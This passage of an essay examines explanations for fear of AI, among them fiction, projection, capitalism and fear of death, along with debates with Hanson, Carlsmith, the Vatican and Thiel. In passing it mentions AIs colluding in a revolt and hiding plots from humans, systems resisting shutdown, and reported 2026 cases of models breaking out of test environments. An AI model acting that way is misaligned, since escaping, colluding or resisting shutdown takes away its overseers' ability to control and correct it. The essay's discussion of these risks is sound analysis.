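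Weekendavisen's *Aristotle v. AI* (2023) suggests that people remember the revolts because they make good drama. Aristotle's *Poetics* describes two elements of plot, recognition and a sudden reversal of fortune, and the takeover story combines them when the AI becomes aware of itself and then declares war. This could explain why screenwriters like self-aware machines, but the technical case for fearing AI doesn't depend on self-awareness.

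### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. A hope turns into its fear when people lose control of what AI does for them or to them, roughly as follows.

| Hope | Fear | How losing control leads from one to the other |
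|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | People can't choose what they turn into |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Machines also take the work people wanted to keep |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | People can't stop machines from replacing human company |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | The weapon stops obeying its owner |

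Revolt is only one of the four fears. The scheme classifies themes, so it doesn't measure how many people hold each fear or show whether anyone got it from a novel. Since the 300 works include nonfiction, a scientist's warning and a film script can fall under the same heading. Cave and Dihal do argue that such ideas can influence how people develop and regulate AI, even though they "may be quite detached from the reality of the technology".

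In a lecture, Dihal argues that hopes and fears about AI come in pairs because the humanlike qualities a machine would need to do what people hope for would also give it the autonomy to refuse. If this is true of machines themselves, and not only of stories, authors may keep writing about revolt because they have noticed a real difficulty.

### The machine as a mirror

Other scholars think that takeover stories are really about the people who tell them. Wilde (2025) raises this possibility in his title, *Fear of artificial intelligence or fear of looking in the mirror?*, and his subtitle calls the machine takeover a Western "imaginary", a shared set of images that people use to picture something.

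Szollosy (2015) argues in *Why are we afraid of robots?* that the murderous robots of popular fiction reflect society's anxieties far more than the future of robotics. He explains the fear through *projection*, the psychoanalytic term for attributing one's own unwanted feelings to somebody else. Some psychoanalysts add that another person can act as a "container" for these feelings and make them easier to bear, as a parent does for a frightened child. Szollosy argues that people come to fear robots because robots are unsuitable containers. He also thinks that part of what people fear in robots is their own idealization of reason, science and technology.

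It is difficult to see what would count against this. Someone who denies projecting anything onto robots is behaving just as the theory expects.

*Lemoine Syndrome*, named after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who decided in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, gives a more biological version of this view. It argues that people evolved to infer each other's thoughts, so they assume that an AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged, although it has no wants and only follows orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok". But much of the technical case for concern is about algorithms that run amok while following orders, so the danger is roughly the same even if an AI has no wants.

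In *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Ahmed Tlili (2025) applies *monster theory* to AI. The medievalist Jeffrey Jerome Cohen set out the theory in 1996 as seven theses about what monsters mean to the societies that invent them, and Tlili takes each in turn. One thesis is that a monster embodies the fears and hopes of a particular culture, as AI embodies worries about jobs and privacy along with hopes for better medicine. Another is that a monster upsets categories, as an AI-generated painting does when people ask who its author is.

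Tlili's sixth thesis is that fear of the monster is "really a fear of the self", and he suggests that fear of a rogue AI often reflects fear of humanity's own destructiveness. This thesis supports the mirror reading most, but it doesn't come from Cohen, whose sixth thesis was that fear of the monster is really a kind of desire.

Tlili illustrates the second thesis, that the monster always escapes, with machine-learning systems that reach solutions their makers find puzzling, sometimes with unintended consequences. These systems do behave this way, so anyone who fears AI for this reason is responding to the technology itself rather than to stories about monsters. The rest of the argument relies on analogy and offers no data, and the theses are so broad that they would probably fit nuclear power or social media too.

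### Capitalism as the thing people fear

The science fiction author Ted Chiang said in an interview that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", meaning fears about how capitalism will use technology against people. Blix and Glimmer (2025) quote the remark in *Why We Fear AI* and build an argument on it. They accept that frightening talk about AI can work as marketing, but this doesn't explain why the stories appeal to people who have nothing to sell.

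Their argument starts with machines that cannot talk. An oil well is a technology that can extract oil, but it is also capital, an asset that has to earn a profit, so it must extract oil. A chief executive who preferred to leave the oil in the ground would soon be replaced. The machinery therefore seems to have a will that belongs to nobody. The critic Mark Fisher thought that people find this almost impossible to imagine and keep supposing that somebody is in charge.

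Chatbots create a similar puzzle, because people cannot help imagining an author with intentions behind a text, even when they know a program assembled it. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer suspect that people solve both puzzles by imagining a single mind behind the chatbot's words and giving it the only will they have ever encountered in a machine, the drive for profit.

Blix and Glimmer's main example is a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paper clips turns the Earth into them. They compare it to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants brooms to fetch water and can't stop them from flooding the house. They say that companies also follow the rule that more is always better, but that the paper-clip story presents this fault of capital as a fault of the machine's intelligence.

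This reading and the religious one are competing explanations of the same fear, and they lead to different predictions. If the fear comes from the idea of the Last Judgement, it should be strongest where Christianity has been strongest. If it comes from living under capitalism, it should vary with class, and a factory worker in Shenzhen should be about as likely to feel it as one in Ohio. Blix and Glimmer say that a chief executive may feel the drive for profit as their own will, whereas an AI researcher who could be fired for discussing risks will feel it as a threat. That describes Coxon fairly well, since part of his complaint was that the companies were racing each other.

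This explanation fits Eric Schmidt less well. The former head of Google also calls AI an existential risk, and he is much more likely to own the machines than to lose his job to them. Blix and Glimmer reply that he and union members must fear different things. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the industry's claims of existential risk to fiction and calls them an unconscious defence, in which fear of autonomous machines takes the place of responsibility for the industry's environmental and social damage. That may be right, but if the theory can attribute fear of AI to either powerlessness or guilt, it is hard to think of anyone whose fear would count against it.

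The comparison with capital can also make the technical case look stronger. If nobody inside an oil company can stop it from pursuing a harmful goal, people have already lost control of one kind of system they built. AI companies under the same pressure have a reason to release systems before they are safe. Blix and Glimmer point out that mines and wells have "only ever operated through the action of human beings". Workers can therefore refuse to operate them. Hollywood's writers and actors used the same power in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. An AI system that could run a mine without workers would take that power away.

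### Does fiction change what people believe about AI?

Explanations based on inherited religion, projection or capitalism all seem to fit the fear of AI once somebody has described it, so a good fit is weak evidence for any of them. The view that the fear comes from stories is easier to test. Researchers could show one group a film about a machine revolt and another group a different film, then compare what the two groups believe about AI.

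There is little direct evidence for this view. Much of the research people might cite measures how much fiction an audience has seen, or how people respond to something other than fiction.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. It also describes a British survey in which Cave and colleagues presented eight common narratives about AI, most of which aroused more concern than excitement. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the benefits outweighed the concerns for only two of these narratives, including the idea that AI could make life easier, and that a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots. Films may well explain the association with robots, but people can find a story about AI worrying even if their worry didn't come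 from stories. And if about four in five people have seen a film like *The Terminator*, seeing one can't explain much of the difference between people who fear AI and people who don't.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments that come closer to testing storytelling. Some participants went through a simulation in which AI made a distant policy risk personal to them. Others read a short scenario by an expert or wrote about an unrelated topic. The simulation shifted attitudes more than the expert's scenario did, by 0.54 standard deviations when the subject was satellite cybersecurity and by 0.16 when it was science funding. The difference may have been smaller for science funding because people already had firmer views on it, as it had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If so, fiction may have shaped opinion about AI most when few people had heard any arguments about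 it, and would matter less after the publicity of 2026. But neither experiment was about AI risk, and a personalized simulation is not much like a film.

People also change their minds about AI without any fiction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) followed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI rose by 6 percentage points. Most gave the same answer as before, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Those who had known least about the subject started with estimates similar to everyone else's but tended to change them most. People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical of the public, and the rise may not have lasted. Still, they had presumably seen films about AI long before that day, so the films are unlikely to explain the change.

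Influence can also run from science to fiction. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* traces concern about machines that reproduce and evolve back about 150 years, to writers such as Samuel Butler. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society has destroyed its machines because it feared they would evolve beyond humans. Butler was applying Darwin's new theory to machinery, so the novel contains an argument as well as a story.

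### The automaton in the *Liezi*

If Western fear comes from Western stories, people raised on different stories should be less afraid. The *Liezi*, a Daoist text that many scholars date in its present form to around the fourth century AD, contains one of the oldest tales of a humanlike machine. A craftsman named Yan Shi shows King Mu of Zhou a figure that walks, sings and dances so well that the king takes it for a man. At the end, it winks at the king's concubines. The furious king wants to execute Yan Shi, who takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. When the king removes its heart it can't speak, and without its kidneys it can't walk. Delighted, he asks whether human skill can equal that of the Creator, and takes the figure home.

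The machine misbehaves but doesn't revolt, and only its maker is in danger. The king stops worrying once he can look inside and see how it works, which nobody can yet do as easily with a large AI model.

In August 2020, researchers from Cambridge and the Berggruen Institute's China Center held a workshop on the influence of such classics. Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* reports the view of Gai Fei, who teaches Chinese philosophy at Yunnan University, that Chinese mythology often presents supernatural beings as benign and willing to bless people who treat them well. Humans can also become deities. A superhuman machine might therefore seem less like a rival, and the report concludes that Chinese tradition departs from the Western picture of human masters and machine slaves. According to e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon thought people fear robots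 because they only know how to treat machines as slaves, an idea that *R.U.R.* fits closely.

But Chinese literature also has many dangerous spirits, such as the demons in the novel *Journey to the West* who try to eat the travelling monk. Zhang Baichun, a historian of technology, told the same workshop that ancient Chinese scholars of several schools were wary of new machines. The Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi even disapproved of a device for drawing water from a well, because he thought ingenious machines lead to "a scheming mind".

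Zhang mainly argued that the classics' disapproval did little to stop the Chinese from inventing things. If so, favorable classics may also do little to reassure people there about AI. The Berggruen Institute also notes that Chinese attitudes to AI often seem to mirror the Western idea of master and slave, after 150 years of imported thought and exposure to Hollywood films. Surveys can measure whether people in China or Japan fear AI less, but they can't compare Western audiences with people who have never encountered Western stories about robots.

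## The view that fear of AI is fear of death and of losing meaning

If fear of AI comes from fear of death, it should appear in every culture, because everyone dies. Someone who had never heard of the golem could feel it as strongly as a fan of *The Terminator*.

People who take this view may be making either of two claims. One is that those who dread extinction by AI are really afraid of their own death and have moved that fear onto machines. The other is that people fear surviving AI but no longer being special or useful. The claims need different evidence, and a person could accept one without the other.

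### Becker and terror management theory

The idea that fear of AI is fear of death draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who wrote before AI was a common worry. In *The Denial of Death* (1973) he argued that humans are animals who know they will die, and that they couldn't function if they felt this all the time. They keep it out of mind by taking part in what he called a hero system, a culture's scheme for earning lasting significance. A believer expects heaven, while a scientist hopes to leave behind a discovery. People defend these schemes fiercely, because if their scheme is false, they lose their hope of outlasting death.

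In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski turned Becker's idea into *terror management theory*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People know that they will die, and this knowledge could terrify them.
2. A cultural worldview, meaning a shared picture of the world and of what makes a life worthwhile, holds the terror off. It offers either an afterlife or *symbolic immortality*, the sense of belonging to something that will outlive the individual.
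3. The worldview protects people only if they believe in it and feel that they live up to it. This feeling is self-esteem.
4. Reminders of death should therefore make people defend their worldview more strongly and judge its critics more harshly.

Psychologists call the last step the mortality salience hypothesis. To test it, they typically ask half the participants to write about their own death and the other half about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. After a short distraction, everyone judges something that supports or attacks their worldview. The distraction is needed because, according to the theory, people deal with conscious thoughts of death directly, by pushing them away or telling themselves they are healthy, and fall back on their worldview only after the thoughts have slipped out of attention.

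### Alarm, denial or enthusiasm

Suppose someone reads Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade. The warning reminds them of death, so the theory predicts that their immediate response will be denial. They might push the thought away by calling it science fiction.

How people react later should depend on their worldview. doc.surf's *Terror management theory* lists country, lineage and species among the things that can give people symbolic immortality. Extinction would end all three at once, so a warning of it might cause more dread than an ordinary reminder of death, or stronger denial. According to the theory, people also value being human because it lets them deny that they are mortal animals, as Sharp's (2019) thesis explains. Someone who gets comfort from human superiority should therefore become more hostile to a machine that threatens it.

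But a person who puts their faith in technology should become keener on AI. *Scientific faith* describes an experiment in which 60 staff and students at two British universities wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and those who wrote about death expressed more belief in science. Someone who hopes to upload their mind has even more reason to hold on to AI when they think about dying. (This is the hope of immortality that Cave and Dihal pair with a fear of inhumanity.)

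The theory can therefore predict alarm, denial or enthusiasm. Researchers could still test it by measuring people's worldviews first and then seeing who reacts in which way. But a commentator who explains Coxon's alarm afterwards as fear of death could have explained his indifference the same way. The explanation also applies to the commentator, since believing that AI can't kill anyone is comforting.

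The word "displaced" is also a problem, because extinction by AI would include the death of the person who fears it. A passenger whose plane has lost an engine is afraid of dying, and nobody thinks this fear is really about something else. To show that fear of AI is displaced, one would have to show that it is out of proportion to the danger, or that it continues after the person stops believing in the danger.

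### Studies of death anxiety and AI

If fear of AI is displaced fear of death, people who are more anxious about death should also be more anxious about AI. Ermut (2024) tested something close to this in a Turkish master's thesis, *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*. In the study, 323 adults, recruited mostly through social media, completed questionnaires on existential concerns, anxiety about AI and general attitudes to AI. Existential concerns had a correlation of 0.23 with AI anxiety, so each statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Their correlation with general attitudes to AI was 0.02, which is practically zero.

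Even the 5% may have little to do with death. Only five of the 22 questions on existential concerns formed the death anxiety scale, and the AI questionnaire covered things like job loss and learning to use AI, not extinction. Some people also worry more than others about nearly everything, which could produce Ermut's correlation without any displacement. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports an online study in which less neurotic and less lonely people had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact.

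*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reports a Saudi survey of 300 people about anxieties that recent developments in AI had caused them. Of these, 96% reported fear of death and 92.7% reported anxiety about meaninglessness. Because the questions were about anxiety caused by AI, the results can't show that people feared death first and then came to fear AI because of it.

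Experiments are better suited to that question, and the few that exist don't favour displacement. In one, 196 people considered having an operation by an autonomous robot surgeon, some after thinking about death. Thinking about death made people trust a machine-like robot more and made them more willing to let it operate, but had no additional effect when the robot looked human. People who are thinking about death may welcome whatever might keep them alive, but that is the opposite of moving their fear onto the machine. With about 49 people in each group, the study isn't strong evidence either way. Gruber (2020) tested the reverse in *The effects of caregiving robots on mortality salience with the elderly* by showing people a video of a care robot, and found no significant difference in death anxiety or thoughts of death.

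Two findings also fit this view poorly. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) found that people perceive more threat from AI when the wording uses "we" rather than "I". If the underlying fear were of one's own death, one might expect "I" to have the stronger effect. In a survey of 159 Americans by Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, reported in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (2025), more religious participants expected worse consequences from AI surpassing human intelligence (a correlation of 0.21). If fear of AI is displaced fear of death, and belief in an afterlife calms that fear, one would expect the opposite. But the sample was small, and being religious is only a rough guide to what someone believes about death.

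### Many Labs 4

None of these studies is very informative alone, so the displacement claim relies heavily on the general theory, which once looked very well supported. A meta-analysis of 164 studies, cited in *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality*, found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions, a moderate to large effect for psychology.

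In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories tried to repeat one of the theory's standard experiments with more than 2,200 participants. In the original study (Greenberg and colleagues, 1994), Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. About half the laboratories, chosen at random, designed their own version from the published description. The others used a procedure the organizers had worked out with several of the original researchers. The organizers wanted to test whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, but couldn't, because neither group found the effect.

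The final estimate was a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Three defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, objected that the plan registered in advance required at least 40 participants in each condition. When they counted only the laboratories that met this minimum, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalyzed the data under 45 combinations of rules about which participants and laboratories to include. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

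The *Many Labs 4* laboratories collected data from September 2016 to May 2017, on either side of Donald Trump's election, when an essay about America may have meant something different to students. One of the original researchers said they wouldn't have run the study then. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, in experiments with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

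A 2025 review by Chen and colleagues covered more than 800 earlier studies, which averaged about 28 participants per group, and found clear signs that researchers had mostly published the results that worked. This could explain why so many of the studies succeeded. The review estimated that an exact repeat of a typical successful study would succeed only 19% to 25% of the time. Chen and colleagues still thought that some of the effects must be real. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a blog post by a critic whose method the review used, says that the whole literature provides no credible evidence for the hypothesis.

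Part of the theory has held up better. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected data from 3,447 people in 11 countries and confirmed that experimenters can bring thoughts of death to mind. But the thoughts were stronger immediately than after a delay, the reverse of what terror management theorists had generally expected.

*Many Labs 4* makes the displacement claim much harder to support, although it didn't cover AI. If thinking about death barely changes how Americans judge an essay about America, there is little reason to expect it to drive their opinions about machines. Becker could still be right that a lifelong dread of death shapes what people believe, since a few minutes of writing in a laboratory may be a poor test of that. But in that case his theory is an interpretation of AI fear with little experimental support, much like Szollosy's idea that people project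 their feelings onto robots.

### Shame in front of machines

The claim about lost meaning doesn't depend on any of this. Günther Anders, whose "Promethean gap" Mudd borrowed, also wrote about "Promethean shame" in a 1956 book whose German title means roughly "the obsolescence of human beings". He describes visiting a technology exhibition in California in the 1940s with a friend he calls T. When the machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his clumsy body, and more generally of having been born rather than manufactured.

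Anders connected this shame with death. A burned-out light bulb can be replaced with an identical one, which gives the product a kind of immortality, but a person has no replacement. People normally take pride in being irreplaceable, but Anders thought that in front of machines they experience it as a defect.

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, says that people now project a similar fear of obsolescence onto AI, and discusses this as part of how they overestimate its risks. She places it in a long history of fears about new technologies, including the steam engine and nuclear energy. Anders is an odd ally for this argument, because he thought people were far too calm about nuclear weapons and spent decades campaigning against them.

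Some evidence suggests that capable machines make people feel diminished. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which exposure to highly capable robots reduced people's sense of mastery, which in turn made them want clearer social hierarchies. According to the American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans*, consumers who see AI advertised as better than humans tend to perceive it as a threat to humanity, and they think less of the brand.

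Someone with no pride at stake could react to the same advertisement in the same way, because an AI that outperforms people is also, according to the technical case, harder for them to control. The reaction therefore doesn't show that wounded pride explains the fear. The survey by Coelho and colleagues has a similar problem. According to its introduction, AI may threaten people's sense of being unique, but one of the survey questions is whether they are concerned that AI "will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable". A person who agrees might mind being surpassed, or might only mind the loss of control. An experiment could separate the two by describing one AI that is brilliant and easy to switch off, and another that is mediocre and impossible to switch off.

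### Purpose when machines do everything better

Besides their pride, people might lose a more tangible source of meaning. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), argues that most paid work is bad for people and that they should be glad to lose it, provided they still have an income. He worries about life outside work. He thinks a life gets part of its meaning from helping to bring about something valuable, such as a discovery or a cure. If machines produce all the discoveries and cures, people will still benefit from them but will no longer contribute to them.

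Nick Bostrom takes this further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the technical case, but here he assumes that everything goes well. Jobs disappear first, and then many other activities lose their point, because people do them partly for the result. There is less reason to go running if a pill keeps you just as fit, and even parents might find that a machine could look after their child better than they can.

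Both philosophers think a good life would still be possible. Danaher recommends games, which he defines, following Bernard Suits, as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but that wouldn't be golf, and for the same reason a machine can't play the round for the golfer. Bostrom adds pleasure, rich experience and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. He also thinks some purposes will survive because other people or traditions require a human to carry them out.

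This may not console a nurse who finds meaning in her work because patients would be worse off without her. If a machine nurses better than she does, she can't recover that meaning by volunteering, since patients would get worse care from her than from the machine. Golf can give her a goal, but not one that other people need her to reach.

The nurse's worry differs from T.'s shame. The machines at the exhibition took nothing from T., and his hands worked as well afterwards as before. It is reasonable to treat a feeling like his as a symptom and ask what lies behind it. The nurse predicts that something she values will stop being available, and she can give a reason for thinking so. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would make the worry go away. Hers should disappear if AI turned out to be bad at nursing, or if patients still wanted a human nurse. A person who felt just as bad after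 learning this would be more like T.

Becker's theory supports taking the forecast seriously. If people manage their fear of death by contributing to something that will outlast them, then an economy with no use for their contributions would remove a protection they need. The loss would be real even if fear of death is why they need that protection.

None of this explains the fear of extinction, because people can suffer from a lack of purpose only if they are still alive.

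### Hanson on descendants unlike us

The economist Robin Hanson offers an explanation for the fear of extinction in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, an essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He says that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. Then they become deeply uncomfortable, and usually calm themselves by deciding that the scenario is science fiction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have made this harder.

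Hanson argues that the future would be alien even without AI. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so, which would soon give our human descendants values very different from ours. If the change were fast enough, some of them would be alive at the same time as us, and more powerful. They would be misaligned in much the same way as the AI that people fear. Since people don't much fear their great-grandchildren, Hanson concludes that they are treating AI as an outsider. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, blames this partly on prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly on a fear of change that is greater where people know less.

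He compares his scenario with the one in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and kills everyone. He lists three differences: the AI is made of metal, it changes faster, and it is less likely to respect the property rights of obsolete humans. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that the list doesn't highlight that all humans die. Another said that he and his friends generally welcome new technology but still expect superhuman AI to end the human race, which a general fear of change doesn't easily explain.

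In a longer reply, *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken "different" for "dangerous", but points out that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, it isn't prejudice to keep Bob away from power. So Hanson needs to show that AIs would be no more likely than future humans to kill people or to have worthless goals. Hanson's reasons are that companies will design AIs to fill roles made for humans, and that laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that an AI that fits into the economy will have humanlike values. He also doubts that the law would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the physical power.

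Carlsmith takes the point about human descendants more seriously. Hanson notes that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of the future. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone would be glad to have their own values, even beings who wanted to maximize suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of our values after thinking it over. Perhaps Aristotle would, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning drives most changes in values, so he can't assume that Aristotle would approve. If future humans would create a world that we would find worthless even on reflection, this looks like a reason to worry about them too, rather than to stop worrying about AI. Carlsmith admits that he is still uncomfortable with controlling what later generations value.

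One reader defended Hanson by arguing that AIs wouldn't naturally band together against humans. Clever people don't gang up on everyone else, the reader argued, because they have little in common besides being clever. An AI planning a revolt would also have to reveal its plan to other AIs, any of which might report it. Another reader replied that this assumes many of those AIs would be reliably on our side. Researchers could test whether AI systems report each other's plots or join them, and the result wouldn't depend on how people feel about AI.

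## How religious thinkers judge the fear of AI

If Becker was right, a believer who expects heaven should find the end of the world easier to think about than an atheist does. Pope Leo XIV is at best a partial example. On his flight home from France on 28 September 2026, a journalist asked whether he worried that AI could wipe out humanity, and he answered, "I sleep at night," but didn't attribute this to his faith. *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026) also quotes his hope of making sure that AI never reaches "a point where it could destroy humanity". President Trump had called such concerns a hoax, but Leo told reporters that he didn't think they were "fake news", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026).

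Scholars such as Geraci and Singler look for religious patterns in people who mostly deny being religious. Believers such as Leo judge the fear of AI openly from within a faith. Some of them think it is misplaced, some think it is justified, and many think people are right to be afraid but fear the wrong thing.

### *Antiqua et Nova* on misuse and idolatry

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved, sets out the Catholic Church's position on artificial and human intelligence. Its account of human dignity starts from the teaching that God made people in his image. In this account, intelligence is part of that image and belongs to the whole person, body and soul, so it includes loving, choosing and wanting the truth as well as solving problems. AI can perform some tasks better than people do, but in the Vatican's view it doesn't think.

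In its note on AI, the Vatican describes science and technology as a way of working with God, but it is troubled by people who turn to AI for meaning. It considers it idolatry to treat something humans made as a substitute for God, and says AI may be a more seductive idol than a statue because it seems to speak. It adds that such people are really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". This enslavement could happen even if AI were perfectly obedient and never seized power.

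The Vatican discusses existential risk in the note's section on war. It reasons that it is a small step from weapons that kill on their own to machines capable of destruction on a huge scale. Some AI researchers see this as a threat to humanity's survival, and the Vatican grants that the threat "demands serious attention". But in the next paragraph it gives priority to the danger that malicious people will misuse AI. It argues that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and that past atrocities show what people do with power. So the Vatican thinks the fear is justified but that more of it should be directed at human beings.

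This ranking assumes that AI is a "tool". Anyone who accepts the technical case would say that a system that resists being switched off is no longer an extension of anyone's power. The Vatican itself observes in the note that AI can make some choices autonomously and find solutions its programmers didn't foresee. It also calls the risks from AI itself "theoretical", a description that became harder to defend after the news in summer 2026 of models breaking out of test environments. The point about history still holds, though, because if an AI could kill everyone on its own, a person who controlled it could presumably use it to do the same.

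### What *Magnifica humanitas* leaves out

Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. He launched *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") in person in May 2026, alongside Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah. In it, he calls for strong regulation and slower development. He repeats that AI only imitates some functions of human intelligence, and that it has no body, feels no joy or pain, and doesn't understand what it produces. He also rejects transhumanism, with some qualifications.

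Leo sees the main danger in the people who own the technology. He criticizes companies and governments for racing to develop ever more powerful algorithms for commercial or geopolitical dominance. On alignment, he argues that giving AI better morals won't solve the problem while a small group decides what those morals are, because that group would build its own moral vision into systems that everyone else has to use. His worry is therefore about alignment that succeeds, unlike the technical case, which is about what happens if alignment fails.

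Pope Leo's encyclical never mentions AGI or the possibility that a misaligned AI could destroy humanity. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) complains that parts of it read like an AI ethics paper from 2022, and that Leo proposes retraining for job losses that could be far too large for retraining to remedy. Readers of the article were divided. One suspected that the head of an AI company would rather get a lecture on water use than a demand for independent tests before every major release. Another objected that nobody knows whether AI progress will level off, and that warnings that sound exaggerated could backfire.

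In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom suggests why Leo left out the possibility that machines could challenge humanity. Someone who denies that machines have real intelligence may easily assume that they never can. Haggstrom thinks the denial is mistaken but finds it more coherent in a pope than in secular critics who say that AI is "just" statistics. The usual answer to those critics is that intelligence emerges from a brain even though it is just atoms, but a Catholic can reply that people also have souls.

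The explanation is plausible, but *Antiqua et Nova* counts against it. The document also denies that AI can think, yet it takes existential risk seriously. Leo did the same in September. The two positions are consistent because a system's actions can be dangerous whether or not it understands them.

Leo also accepts a premise that many people use to argue for alarm. He writes that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that even they have only a limited understanding of how the systems work. By the autumn he was drawing a stronger conclusion from this kind of ignorance. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a post in which Leo prefers a reliable system to an exceptionally powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". The post was mainly about weapons, but the principle would apply equally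 well to superintelligence.

### Peter Thiel on the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, thinks fear of catastrophe is more dangerous than most of the catastrophes people fear. He set out this view in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, and leaked recordings made them national news the following month. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and has co-written two essays on the theme for *First Things*, a journal of conservative Catholic thought.

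In Christian teaching, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power before Christ returns. Thiel told his audience that this figure might have looked like a mad scientist in earlier centuries but will look different in the twenty-first. He argues that people who fear nuclear war or runaway AI will accept a global authority to prevent them, because these dangers cross borders. That authority would have to watch everyone to enforce its rules, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. According to recordings given to The Guardian, which Arc describes, Thiel expects the Antichrist to arrive as this world government. In his view, people who spread the fear are therefore preparing the way for it. Thiel called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to a Washington Post report that appears in The Week's *Religion*.

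He also has an economic reason. He thinks that without growth, people end up fighting over a fixed stock of resources, and that AI is the only technology likely to bring much growth soon. He would therefore accept more risk from AI than its critics would.

Thiel judges tyranny to be a more neglected danger than AI, a view that doesn't require AI to be safe. The Christian commentator Jerry Bowyer, in *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, agrees and thinks people trade freedom for safety too readily. He also defends Thiel's notorious hesitation when a New York Times columnist asked whether he wanted the human race to survive. Bowyer thinks Thiel does want it to survive but doesn't want would-be global planners to use its survival as "a kind of human shield".

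The political half of this argument is a serious objection to some proposals, and it doesn't depend on religious belief. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need enforcement, and enforcers can abuse their power. But governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty for decades without forming a world state. A company that alone controlled a superintelligent AI might also gain the kind of power that Thiel fears in governments, which is roughly what Leo worries about.

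The theological half of the argument makes it harder to test. If the Antichrist comes disguised as a protector, then a regulator's good intentions become a reason for suspicion, and it isn't clear how the regulator could dispel that suspicion. An investor who offers to protect the world from regulators would be open to the same suspicion.

Most of the theologians' replies are hostile. According to Yuin Labs' *Termites*, Antonio Spadaro, a prominent Jesuit, objected that Thiel turns any attempt to regulate or slow AI into "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist". If that summary is fair, Thiel's theory does not clearly distinguish a world dictatorship from the ban on autonomous weapons that Leo wants governments to pursue. Thiel also lectured to Catholic theologians at the University of Innsbruck. *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, an article on The Nerd Reich,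 a site that opposes him, bases its account of the event on the Austrian magazine Falter and reports a verdict of "problematic" and "unsatisfactory".

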